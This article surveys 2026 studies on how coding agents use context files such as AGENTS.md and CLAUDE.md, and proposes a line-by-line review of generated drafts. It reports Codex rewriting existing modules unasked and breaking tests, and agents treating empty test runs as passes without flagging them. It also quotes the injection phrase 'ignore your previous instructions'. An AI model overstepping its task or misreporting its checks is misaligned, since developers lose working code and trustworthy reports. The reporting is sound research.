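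The first baseline without rules was probably low by chance. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, runs without rules averaged 60.3% over three repetitions, close to the 59.6% average for the seven rule sets in the table. In a later experiment on 35 tasks, the agent solved 65.7% with 18 curated rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% with none. So random rules may have matched curated ones because neither made a difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two baselines to chance.

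Their results also provide little evidence about how well a context file serves its main purpose. The researchers classified 64.9% of the 25,532 rules they collected from GitHub as project-specific and left those out of the experiments. They would have excluded a line such as "Do not edit anything under `src/generated` by hand".

The paper's title refers to a different result, which came from removing the 18 curated rules one at a time. Success fell noticeably when the researchers removed any of three rules, all prohibitions, and rose when they removed any of four others, all positive instructions. One of those four was to follow the existing code style, an instruction that drafts written with Codex's init prompt are likely to include. The clearest case was "do not refactor unrelated code", whose removal lowered success by 20 points, but even that result would not be statistically significant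 after a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

The pattern also changed with the method. The rule against installing new dependencies seemed helpful when the researchers removed it from the full set. But when the agent was given only that rule, it failed 4 of 17 tasks it had previously solved, which put the rule among the three worst. About two of the 17 would be expected to fail by chance. Favoring prohibitions is a reasonable guess, but these data don't establish that it helps.

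The content of rules clearly mattered in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which tested rules that a program had evolved automatically. GPT-5 mini's pass rate on one benchmark was 46% with the evolved rules and 31% with human-written ones, and the evolved rules used almost 40% fewer tokens. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, both kinds of rules passed nearly every task, but the evolved rules cut the average solution from 21.7 to 12.7 lines. So machine-written rules aren't always worse than human-written ones, but this program tuned its rules to measured results, while an init command writes a draft once without testing it.

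### What reviewers accept

Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Toward Instructions-as-Code*, measured the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged, which is a closer measure of whether the team likes the code than passing tests or fast runs. They studied 15,549 of these pull requests from 148 projects, comparing those made before each project's first instruction file with those made after. The files included Copilot's and Cursor's formats as well as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.

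The merge rate rose by at least 20% in 27.7% of projects and fell by at least 20% in 26.4%. If smaller changes are included, it fell in 76 projects, rose in 65 and stayed the same in 7. For example, it rose from 43% to 65% in AutoGPT and fell from 75% to 35% in Microsoft's adx-mon.

These percentages are relative to the earlier rate, and a project could be included with only five pull requests before the file and five after it. If a project merged two of the first five and three of the next five, that counts as a 50% rise. With numbers this small, one would expect large swings in both directions even if the files did nothing. There was also no comparison group of projects without files, so changes in the agents, the models or the difficulty of the tasks could hide a real effect or look like one.

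Arabat and Sayagh found that files had a median length of 976 words where the merge rate rose by at least 20%, and 569 words where it fell by at least 20%. Files in the first group also had more subheadings. They recommend elaborate, well-structured files, but teams that write long files may also choose suitable tasks for their agents and review the work more carefully, which could also raise the merge rate. The Agentic AI Foundation instead recommends short files, which it says perform better, based on patterns across repeated runs. Zarzycki cites an experiment by McMillan in which a file's layout made little difference to whether agents followed it. None of these findings suggests that a team can raise its merge rate by having an agent write a longer file.

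Arabat and Sayagh didn't separate generated files from handwritten ones. One of their examples, the boxtribute project's file, is probably a mixture, because Copilot and a developer worked it out together in a long discussion. The median time to merge an agent's pull request there then fell from 71.5 to 22.4 hours. Merging became significantly faster in boxtribute and seven other projects, but significantly slower in 13.

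### Explaining the disagreement

Some of the disagreement disappears once the outcomes and the authors of the files are side by side.

| Study | Who wrote the text | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | An init command, or the project | Tests passed, cost | No significant change in success against no file, higher cost |
| Khatri | The project (author unchecked), plus a generated wiki for two projects | Tests passed | No detectable effect |
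| Lulla and colleagues | The project (author unchecked) | Time, tokens | Faster, less output |
| Vercel | A program, from the vendor's documentation | Tests passed | 53% to 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The researchers, or the community (author unchecked) | Tests passed | Above one baseline, level with another |
| Arabat and Sayagh | The project (author mostly unknown) | Pull requests merged | About as many rises as falls |

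The studies by Lulla and colleagues and by Gloaguen and colleagues conflict on cost but not on correctness, which only Gloaguen and colleagues measured. Khatri describes the two studies as contradicting each other, but an agent can finish sooner and still solve the same number of tasks.

Khatri also suggests that the two groups drew tasks of different difficulty because each used a single family of agents, Codex in one case and Claude in the other. Gloaguen and colleagues in fact tested both families and a third. Costs rose on average across all three, so the choice of agent is unlikely to explain the conflict.

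A context file can only change the score on tasks that the agent solves some of the time. In Khatri's test, 6 of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were like this for only one of them. If researchers choose tasks to suit one agent, a context file may therefore not be able to change another agent's score much.

The choice of tasks also changes the size of an effect. With random rules, Zhang and colleagues' agent solved 37 of the 58 selected tasks, compared with 29 in the first run without rules, a gain of almost 14 percentage points. If the other 442 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were unaffected, those eight extra successes would raise the success rate over the whole set by 1.6 points. Even if the gain were real, it would then be no larger than the differences Gloaguen and colleagues couldn't tell apart from chance.

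Whether a person or a machine wrote the file explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. Vercel's index and Khatri's wiki were both machine-made, but the index helped a great deal and the wiki didn't help at all. Only Gloaguen and colleagues directly compared init drafts with developers' files, and Zarzycki notes that files of mixed origin complicate any such comparison.

The benefit of a file depended more on what the agent would have known or looked up without it. Vercel's index pointed agents to facts they needed and didn't have, while the failures Khatri examined mostly had causes other than missing information. The warning in opshin told the agent something it could otherwise learn only by waiting, and it affected the time taken but not the number of tasks solved. Generated files began to help a little when Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the documentation.

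This explanation comes from comparing studies that also differ in their agents, tasks and projects. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks with two files that differ only in whether they contain the information the tasks need. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* notes that it is still unclear which kinds of instructions cause these files' effects.

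## What agents do when a line is wrong or out of date

Tests of whole context files average the effects of good and bad lines. In three experiments from 2026, researchers deliberately gave agents wrong instructions. When an instruction gave the wrong coding convention, agents mostly followed it in new code. When it gave an outdated path or command, they usually took a few extra steps but still fixed the bug.

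### When the file and the code disagree

Suppose a team has switched its program from `print` to logging, but its CLAUDE.md still says "Use print() for progress messages". Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects with conflicts like this one for *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. In each project, three to eight working modules followed one set of conventions and the instruction file specified another. The agent had to add a feature, which involved four or five choices between the two. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions, with the code and the file swapping conventions, so a model's bias toward one convention favoured neither the code nor the file overall.

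Claude Code ran with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol, twice on each project. Of their 720 choices, 649 (90.1%) matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code matched the file in 86.4% of its choices and Codex in 93.9%. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time on just two kinds of choice, money and configuration.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies, yet it followed the file in 86.2% of the choices it made in those runs. In one reply it listed the conventions of four existing modules, "which go against CLAUDE.md", as if the working code were wrong.

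Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 60 runs it followed the file without comment. In the other 20 it also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one case Codex replaced an enumeration, a fixed set of named values, with plain text constants, and the tests could no longer import it. The agents worked unattended with all edits approved in advance. A developer watching might have stopped some of these rewrites.

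The lines in Xu and Wu's files seem to have been worded ordinarily, unlike Zhu and colleagues' rule, which they worded to take precedence over existing code. One of Xu and Wu's lines is "Report warnings and status messages with print()." Agents also don't need the emphatic lead-in that Claude Code puts before the file in order to follow it, since Codex adds no such text and followed the file more often.

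### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the harness delivers the two sources. The instruction file reaches the model in a user message, while the code reaches it as tool output when the agent opens a module. AI companies train models to prioritize users' instructions over tool output, because a web page or file may contain planted text such as "ignore your previous instructions". The line about `print` gets the same priority, even though it is an outdated description of the code written as a command.

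If this is right, agents should follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and another instruction should be able to reverse the outcome, and both happened. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's own instruction file saying that existing code takes precedence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. But an agent explicitly told to follow the code would probably do so whatever had made it follow the file before. A better test would give the model the same line once as an instruction and once as tool output.

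An earlier experiment comes closer to that test, and its result doesn't fit the explanation neatly. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) wrote ten rules into a document called STYLE.md and made the existing modules break either four or all ten of them. The agents apparently had to open the document with their tools, as they did the code, yet they followed it on every contested decision in all 39 trials. The tasks seem to have told agents to read the document, which may have given it the weight of a user's instruction. An explicit rule may also be easier to act on than a pattern the agent has to infer. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open.

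In some trials, the document required a worse practice than the existing code used, and agents followed the document. They divided money into floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code kept whole cents. So they weren't just writing sensible code that the document happened to recommend.

Mohammadi and colleagues also measured what a wrong document costs compared with none. They ran ten trials per condition and scored 3,385 decisions.

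| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| A document that agreed with the code | 100% |
| Only the code, which used the better form | 33% |
| A document that called for the worse form | 0% |

A wrong document was therefore worse than silence, but a correct one gained twice as much as a wrong one lost. If agents always follow a line, adding it raises the share of right choices when

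p > q

where p is the probability that the line is right and q is the probability that the agent would choose correctly without it. In this experiment q was about one third, so a line with an even chance of being right would have been worth having. But q can be much higher. In Zhu and colleagues' test, for example, agents almost always copied uniform endpoints. If the team wants what those endpoints do, a correct line adds almost nothing there, and a wrong one spoils nearly every choice.

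### Outdated commands and paths

A command that names a missing folder fails as soon as the agent runs it, but a wrong convention can go into finished code without causing an error. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested three stale lines from active open-source projects. Each line had been correct until the maintainers moved some code, and each stayed in its file through at least two later edits.

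The first line gave the command for running one group of tests in pyflow, a tool that analyses Python programs. The second, a step in the instructions for adding a component to the Rust project aghub, named the folder for the new code. The third named the file containing a particular interface in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models.

The researchers prepared 22 bugs, most of them small defects they had planted. Claude Code tried to fix each bug with all three versions of the line: stale, corrected and removed. It made several attempts at each with Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 732 runs. In the table, the calls and tokens are for Sonnet, whose runs varied less, and the other columns cover both models.

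| Line | Version | Runs that used the old path | Bugs fixed | Tool calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | Stale | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 195,000 |
| Test command | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 5.8 | 152,000 |
| Test command | Removed | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 222,000 |
| Procedure | Stale | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.9 | 294,000 |
| Procedure | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 6.8 | 249,000 |
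| Procedure | Removed | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 283,000 |
| Code location | Stale | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.3 | 157,000 |
| Code location | Corrected | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.5 | 162,000 |
| Code location | Removed | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.3 | 157,000 |

An outdated line affected agents when their task led them to what it named and gave them no other starting point. Every fix in pyflow ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent used the outdated test command. The outdated line in cog gave the old location of the interface file, but no bug required that file, so no agent looked for it. The cog tasks therefore don't show that outdated locations are harmless.

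With the procedure in aghub, agents used the old folder less often when the bug report was more specific. When the report was vague ("some agent descriptor behavior is wrong"), Haiku used the old folder in 20 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 19 of 20. When it named the faulty function and the function's current module, Haiku searched for the function name, and it used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet still looked there in 12 of 20.

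The stale test command added little measured work. Sonnet made two more tool calls per run with it than with the corrected command, an increase of about a third. This is the only difference in effort that Mehtiyev and colleagues could detect for any of the three lines, and it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The difference in tokens isn't significant. Haiku made fewer calls with the stale command (16.0 against 18.2), but its runs varied too much to support a conclusion. Still, every later session that reaches the line may repeat the extra work, and a one-line edit would correct it.

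More worryingly, some checks tested nothing. With the old test folder gone, the test program found no tests and exited with an error. But agents had piped its output through `tail` or `head`, which shorten long output, so the shell reported the success of that command instead of the error. In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. Later checks did run them, and the bugs in this study were easy. On a harder task, an agent that mistakes an empty check for a pass could stop too early.

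### Silent adoption and silent recovery

Before first using the outdated path, agents cited the instruction file in only 2 of 133 affected runs. They opened it in none, because the harness had already loaded it. Someone reading the session log therefore usually sees an agent going to a missing folder for no apparent reason. Sonnet copied the whole test command in 35 of its 40 runs.

In 130 of the 133 runs, the agent reached the right tests or the current folder, mostly by searching the repository, after a median of two further calls. Only 21 final replies mentioned that the outdated line didn't match the repository. None recommended correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the task was to fix a bug, but the next session starts with the same error.

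Sonnet 5.5 reported far more in Xu and Wu's experiment, where it mentioned the conflict in nearly every run. This may be because a disputed convention affects the code the agent hands over, which gives it a reason to explain its choice, whereas it has already worked around a missing folder by the time it writes its reply. The timing fits this explanation. Sonnet usually mentioned the missing test folder when it found the problem near the end of the run, while checking its fix. When the bug report was vague, it found the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it.

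### Detecting drift

Vasilopoulos (2026) reports in *Codified Context* that outdated lines also misled agents in everyday work on a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation, which he built with Claude Code. His agents worked from about 26,000 lines of context, including 34 documents on individual subsystems, which the AI wrote and updated under his direction. At least twice, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. A document on combat still referred to data fields that the project had replaced, so an agent connected the damage calculations to the old fields. The code looked correct, and the error showed up only in testing. Keeping the documents current took Vasilopoulos one to two hours a week. These are one developer's observations, without a comparison group.

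His drift detector is a script that a hook runs at the start of each session. It checks recent commits against a list of which source files belong to which document, and adds a warning to the session's context if source files have changed but their document hasn't. Because the script doesn't compare the document's text with the code, it can warn about harmless changes, and it misses a document that was wrong from the start as long as nobody changes the code.

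Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, check the text of context files against the code. They extract names, such as those of functions and files, from a context file and search for each one in the source code, both as of the commit that added the context file and in the current version. A name counts as stale if it appears in the earlier version but not in the current one. The search is simple enough to run automatically on every change. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names by hand and found that 32 were outdated. The rest were false alarms or unclear cases, often because an ordinary English word had matched something in the code.

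This method ignores names that are missing from both versions, so it would miss paths that a draft invented. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian estimate that 56% of the wrong paths in context files were wrong from the start and 44% had gone stale. A checker could flag every missing path, but that would raise many more false alarms. Only 31% of the sampled paths that had never existed were real errors, and most of the others were examples, placeholders or paths outside the repository. Of the sampled paths that had gone stale, 30 of 32 were real errors.

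The best moment to catch a stale path is the commit that moves the code. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of stale paths, usually in that same commit. The unfixed paths had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

All these checks work on names and files, so they can find a missing test folder, which an agent would have discovered and worked around anyway. But they can't detect whether the team still wants a line like "Use the old library for HTTP requests", and an agent that follows such a line can put the old library into the finished code.

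### Guesses that were never true

Xu and Wu call their instruction files stale, but they wrote the files and the conflicting code at the same time, so the lines were never true. Their results therefore apply directly to some errors in generated files. If an init command writes a line that contradicts the code, agents will probably follow it about as readily as a line that used to be correct.

Most wrong guesses about preferences, though, match the code, because the drafting agent took them from it. If all thirty of the web shop's modules use named exports and the file says "Use named exports", Claude Code has no conflict to report, no command fails, and a drift detector finds nothing. Only someone who knows that the team doesn't care about exports can recognise the error. None of these experiments covers this case, since they all score agents against something visible in the repository.

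In the half-converted HTTP repository, a rule to use the old library matches thirty modules and contradicts ten. Xu and Wu's projects each used one convention throughout, so their results don't show what an agent does with a rule that only some of the code follows.

Mehtiyev and colleagues found that correcting a stale line works better than deleting it. When the procedure was deleted, agents still guessed the old folder in a quarter of runs. When the test command was deleted, Sonnet needed as many calls as with the wrong command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. But the researchers chose lines whose correct version was in the project's history. If a line wrongly guesses what a team prefers, the history has no correct version, so somebody has to ask the team. If nobody can answer, deleting the line is safer, at least where agents would then copy suitable code nearby.

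### Giving existing code precedence

In the added sentence, Xu and Wu told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a repository's documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in their final reply. With this sentence, the share of choices that matched the code reached 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex. Codex stopped rewriting existing modules, and its test pass rate rose from 78.8% to 100%. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

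This is a large effect for one sentence, and nobody has to find the outdated line first. A developer can add the sentence once to `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` or `~/.codex/AGENTS.md`, and it applies to all their projects. But colleagues who don't have it may get different code from the same repository and request.

The main drawback is that the sentence works only if the code is right whenever the two disagree. Xu and Wu designed their projects so that it was. In real projects, teams also write rules to change what the code does. Of the 184 dependency rules (rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries) that Ghimire and Damian checked, 33 were demonstrably broken on the day they were written, usually by older code. Only four appeared to hold at first and break later. When a rule of this kind conflicts with the code, it is therefore much more likely that the code doesn't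 follow the rule yet than that the rule is out of date.

One of these projects has a rule against importing MUI, a library of interface components, because the team is "actively removing it". The code had 132 MUI imports when the rule appeared and still had 74 when the researchers took their snapshot. An agent with the precedence sentence could reasonably conclude from those 74 imports that it should use MUI for the next dialog box. It might instead take the explanation to mean that the mismatch is intended, but Xu and Wu didn't test this kind of rule.

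As a compromise, teams could keep only the request to report conflicts. Claude Code reported them in nearly every run without the sentence, so this would mainly help Codex users. Nobody has tested this half of the sentence alone, however, and if the agent works unattended, the developer learns of the conflict only after the agent has written the code. Teams could also exempt rules meant to change existing code, but they would have to mark those rules, and Ghimire and Damian found that most files don't.

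The precedence sentence also can't correct a wrong guess that the code supports, and it can undermine a later correction. Suppose the team with the half-converted HTTP repository replaces the generated rule with "Use the new library in new modules". The new line is right, but it contradicts thirty of the forty existing modules, including any that agents wrote under the old rule. An agent told to follow existing code may well keep using the old library.

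## Reviewing a generated draft line by line

A reviewer has to check whether each rule is accurate and also find out who decided it, because a wrong guess about what the team wants can match the code exactly. The procedure below is an untested proposal based on the earlier findings about redundant, outdated and guessed lines. It starts with questions that the repository alone can answer, so there are fewer lines to ask colleagues about.

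### Five questions for each line

1. Is it true now? Run every command in a fresh copy of the repository and search for every path. For a rule, look for code that breaks it. If the repository shows the right version, correct the line and continue with the corrected text.
2. Can the agent find it unaided? It can if the information is in a folder listing, the README or a file that the agent has to open for its task anyway.
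3. Does a linter (a program that checks code for style and likely errors) or a test already enforce it? One way to find out is to break the rule on purpose and run the checks.
4. Did a person decide it? A design document, a review comment or a colleague's memory is evidence of a decision, but a pattern in the code isn't.
5. Does it apply to most tasks?

| Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The line is false, and the repository doesn't show the right version | Delete, or ask the team if it concerns a preference |
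| The agent will find the information without help | Delete |
| A linter or test already enforces the rule | Delete |
| Nobody can point to a decision behind the rule | Ask the team |
| The line is right, but only a few tasks need it | Move |
| The line is a useful fact for most tasks | Keep as a description |
| A person decided the rule, and most tasks need it | Keep as a rule, with the reason |

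Whether the agent can find something unaided is often a matter of judgement, and Anthropic's advice is inconsistent. Anthropic recommends CLAUDE.md for the project layout, among other things, and gives a line saying where the API handlers are as an example of a good instruction. Yet Claude Code's `/doctor` command proposes cutting directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews from a committed CLAUDE.md, while keeping pitfalls, reasons and conventions that differ from a tool's defaults. The `/doctor` criteria fit the ETH Zurich results better, since overviews brought no consistent gain there. A command that nearly every task needs can stay even if the agent could work it out, because Sonnet took extra steps to do so in Mehtiyev and colleagues' test.

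A variant of the command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, looks for missing files and commands, contradictions between files, and instructions written for older models. It changes nothing until the user asks for the edits. The audit helps check whether lines are true, but it can't recover a decision that nobody wrote down.

Anthropic's *Using CLAUDE.md files* recommends that each addition solve a problem the developer has encountered. An init command can rarely meet that standard, because the agent hasn't worked on the project yet. It therefore helps to ask colleagues whether anything has ever gone wrong without a given rule. An open question such as "Which library should new modules use?" is better than "We use Requests, right?", because a busy colleague may simply agree with the second.

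In Claude Code, the two main places for lines that few tasks need are path-scoped rules and skills. A path-scoped rule is a file in `.claude/rules/` that loads when the agent reads or edits a matching file. It is safer than a skill for a line that applies to only one folder, because loading it doesn't depend on the model. Splitting CLAUDE.md into imports saves no context, since the harness loads them all at launch.

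### A ten-line draft

In this example, the HTTP repository from earlier is a Python service half-converted from Requests to HTTPX. Codex has opened eight of its forty HTTP modules and drafted this short AGENTS.md.

| | Line in the draft | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This service collects prices from partner shops and stores them in PostgreSQL. | Delete | The README starts with the same information. |
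| 2 | HTTP modules are in `src/clients`, shared helpers in `src/common` and tests in `tests`. | Delete | A folder listing shows this. |
| 3 | Run `pytest` before every commit. | Correct, then keep as a rule | Plain `pytest` also runs tests that call partners' real servers. The team's automated build leaves those out. |
| 4 | Format code with four-space indentation and a maximum line length of 100 characters. | Delete | The formatter fixes both at every commit. |
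| 5 | Use Requests for all HTTP calls so that timeouts and retries stay consistent. | Ask the team | Ten modules use HTTPX, and no document mentions a choice. |
| 6 | Follow the existing code style. | Delete | Agents readily imitate nearby code anyway, and here the code has two HTTP styles. |
| 7 | Write commit messages in the imperative mood, such as "Add price parser". | Ask the team | Most messages look like this, but no document asks for it. |
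| 8 | To add a partner, create a client, register it in `src/partners.py`, add a fixture and update `docs/partners.md`. | Move to a skill | The steps are right, but most tasks don't add a partner. |
| 9 | See `docs/rate-limits.md`. | Expand, then keep as a description | The limits come from contracts, so the code doesn't show them, and the bare link gives no reason to open the document. |
| 10 | Put new HTTP modules in `src/http`. | Delete | The folder no longer exists, and the corrected line would repeat the folder listing. |

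The line about Requests is wrong, even though it is specific and gives a sensible reason. The agent made up that reason. Counting modules seems to confirm the line, since most use Requests, and the agent's small sample had about a 91% chance of giving the same result. Only the version history shows the move to HTTPX.

The maintainer sends the team one message with two questions: which library new HTTP modules should use and why, and whether anyone wants a particular form of commit message. A colleague replies that new modules should use HTTPX, because Requests can't make asynchronous calls, and that the team converts old modules in separate pull requests. Nobody has a view on commit messages, so the maintainer deletes that line. The final file is:

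> Before committing, run `pytest -m "not live"`. Plain `pytest` also calls partners' real servers.
>
> Use HTTPX in new HTTP modules. We are replacing Requests because it cannot make asynchronous calls. Do not convert existing modules; we do that in separate pull requests.
>
> `docs/rate-limits.md` lists how often each partner allows us to call its server.

The draft had 98 words. The final file has 54, and another 17 are now in a skill. The entry on HTTP libraries grew from 13 words to 28 because the draft's rule was wrong and the correct one is more complicated. The entry's last sentence is meant to stop agents from converting old modules to match the file, as Codex did in a quarter of its runs in Xu and Wu's experiment. If a developer's personal instructions give existing code precedence, which is the fix Xu and Wu tested, the agent may still use Requests in a new module.

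### Five configuration smells

Several faults in this draft are what Dos Santos and colleagues call configuration smells, meaning signs of a likely problem. They looked for these smells in the context files of 100 popular projects. Their catalogue contains Init Fossilization and five others.

| Smell | Meaning | Example in the draft | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lint Leakage | Rules that automatic checks already cover | Indentation and line length | 62 | 58 |
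| Context Bloat | An overlong file, counted from 200 lines | None | 42 | No check, as the count is a simple cut-off |
| Skill Leakage | Instructions that only a few tasks need | Steps for adding a partner | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting Instructions | Lines that contradict each other | `src/clients` and `src/http` | 28 | 16 |
| Blind Reference | A link with no explanation of what it leads to | `docs/rate-limits.md` | 16 | 14 |

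A language model checked the files for every smell except Context Bloat, and one of the researchers then reviewed its findings. It was least reliable on contradictions, where 12 of its 28 findings were false alarms. A maintainer who asks an agent to find conflicting lines should read each pair before deleting anything.

The real examples resemble the invented ones. The file in the inkline project gave `packages/ui/components` as the location for components and, further down, `packages/components` as the location for new ones. The file in quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines, had five steps for adding support for another operating system. The longest file, in javascript-obfuscator, had 1,477 lines, including a 22-line list of product features that belongs in a README.

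The catalogue is based on practitioners' articles rather than measurements of harm. Dos Santos and colleagues read the first 30 results of a Google search and kept 14 articles, six of them from companies such as Anthropic and GitHub. They took the 200-line cut-off from Anthropic's documentation, so the 42 cases of Context Bloat are files longer than Anthropic advises. Of the 100 projects, 91 had at least one smell. That could mean most popular projects hinder their agents, or that many of these faults do little damage.

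Maintainers sometimes agree that a flagged section doesn't belong in the context file. The researchers flagged the Python style guide in the AGENTS.md of Google's adk-python as Lint Leakage. After they collected their sample, the project's maintainers moved the guide into a skill. By the researchers' definition, deleting it would have made more sense, at least for the rules that a formatter enforces.

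### Length and layout

Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md, saying that longer files use more context and make the model less likely to follow them. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether length and layout affect how often agents follow a rule. He put a rule in CLAUDE.md that Claude Code must start every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Agents never wrote this comment without the rule, so each comment is a sign that the agent followed the rule.

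The main experiment used Sonnet 4.6 on a small web application, with 50 sessions per condition. With a 25-line context file, agents marked 60.0% of functions, compared with 65.2% at 100 lines, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500. These differences are not statistically significant. Placing the rule at the top or bottom of the file made no detectable difference, nor did using one context file or several.

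More surprisingly, contradicting the marker rule made almost no difference. In some sessions, a second file told the agent to keep comments out of function bodies unless they were documentation. Agents marked 64.1% of functions in those sessions and 63.7% in comparable ones without the contradiction. The marker rule may have held up because it was more specific than the rule against it. When two conflicting lines are equally specific, as with inkline's two folders, the agent still has to pick one.

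File length may still matter despite McMillan's results. The experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file size, and it measured one rule that takes no judgement to apply. It also couldn't detect whether a longer file leads to more violations in total, which can happen even if length doesn't weaken any single rule. If an agent follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it follows every rule in 73% of tasks when the file has three rules, but in only 12% when it has twenty.

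The ETH Zurich comparison can't isolate the effect of length either, because the developers' shorter files also differed in content from the generated ones. The better argument for a 200-line limit is practical, since the file uses tokens in every session and people are more likely to reread a short one. Nothing in McMillan's data suggests that a file gets worse as soon as it passes 200 lines, so a maintainer shouldn't delete a useful warning just to stay under the limit.

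The task and the length of the session mattered more than the layout. Agents marked 45.1% of functions when they changed an existing sidebar and 71.3% when they built a new dashboard. Each additional function an agent wrote in a session was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance on average, although the decline was uneven. In the dashboard task, the compliance rate for component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth on. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis and asks for an independent replication. If it holds, moving an important rule to the top of the file won't keep agents following it late in a long session, but an automatic check would.

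### Wording

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four phrasings of one rule. For each of 86 CTXBENCH tasks, they added the rule as the last line of the project's own context file. It required the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. The direct version began "Add the comment", the conditional one "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibition "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". The fourth version added a reason to the direct one. A session counted as compliant only if every Python function the agent added or changed had the comment.

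| Agent and model | Direct | Direct, with a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional version did worse than both direct ones in every row except the last, where the wording made no significant difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it first has to judge whether the condition applies. This is why the final file above has "Use HTTPX in new HTTP modules" instead of "If you write a new HTTP module, use HTTPX".

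The low figures for the prohibition aren't enough reason to rewrite every "do not". The prohibition in this experiment was a roundabout request for an action, with "never" and "without" in the same sentence, whereas a line such as "Do not edit anything under `src/generated` by hand" forbids something directly. The experiment also tested only one sentence per style, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentences used.

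The evidence for naming exact commands and paths is stronger, though it comes from skill files. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of real skills from before and after maintainers added a rule that names a command, path or identifier. In single answers from 16 open models to requests that needed the rule, compliance was on average 41 percentage points higher with the new version.

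Nearly all of the gain in compliance came from names that the old version didn't contain. For these, compliance started at about 5% and rose by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model. When the old version already mentioned the name, compliance started at 61% and rose by only 8 points. Many of those additions restated an existing rule, so repeating a rule for emphasis seems to achieve little. Revisions that changed only prose or examples raised compliance with the existing rules by less than 2 points.

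The effect also appeared when agents carried out tasks in a test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of tasks with the old skill and 81% with the new one. Wang and colleagues didn't compare exact wording with vague wording, so their results only indirectly support Anthropic's advice to write "Run `npm test` before committing" instead of "Test your changes". Part of the benefit comes from stating a rule, which raised compliance by 15 points more than merely mentioning the command or path.

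Their results also show how much benefit can be lost by moving a line into a skill. When agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, they kept about half of the gain in required actions on average. Sonnet 4.5 kept all of it, while three open models kept about 38%. Moving the steps for adding a partner is a reasonable risk, because an agent with that task has an obvious reason to open a skill called "add-partner". A warning that agents wouldn't think to look for should stay in the context file.

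Exact wording also makes an agent more likely to follow a wrong line. "Use Requests for all HTTP calls" names a library and gives a direct order, so it is easy to follow even when it is wrong for the project. A reviewer should therefore decide what a line should say before improving its style.

Good wording still doesn't guarantee that agents will follow a rule. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories, using scripts to check whether each commit complied with the instructions in the context file. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those that agents followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. The researchers were able to write such scripts for most instructions whose effects are visible in the code. A team could write one for a rule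 it cares about, enforce the rule in the automated build, and then remove it from the context file.

### Marking where a line came from

A reviewer who finds out which lines are decisions should record it so that the next person doesn't have to repeat the work. Including the reason for a rule helps the team see when it can delete the rule. For example, the line about replacing Requests can go once every module uses HTTPX. Naming an owner gives readers someone to ask, preferably a team, since individuals leave. A date lets readers compare the rule with later changes to the code. A label such as "inferred from 8 of 40 modules, not confirmed" keeps readers from mistaking a guess for a decision.

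Owners and dates are mainly for people, so they can go into a comment:

`<!-- HTTPX rule: platform team, 14 October 2026. Delete when no module imports Requests. -->`

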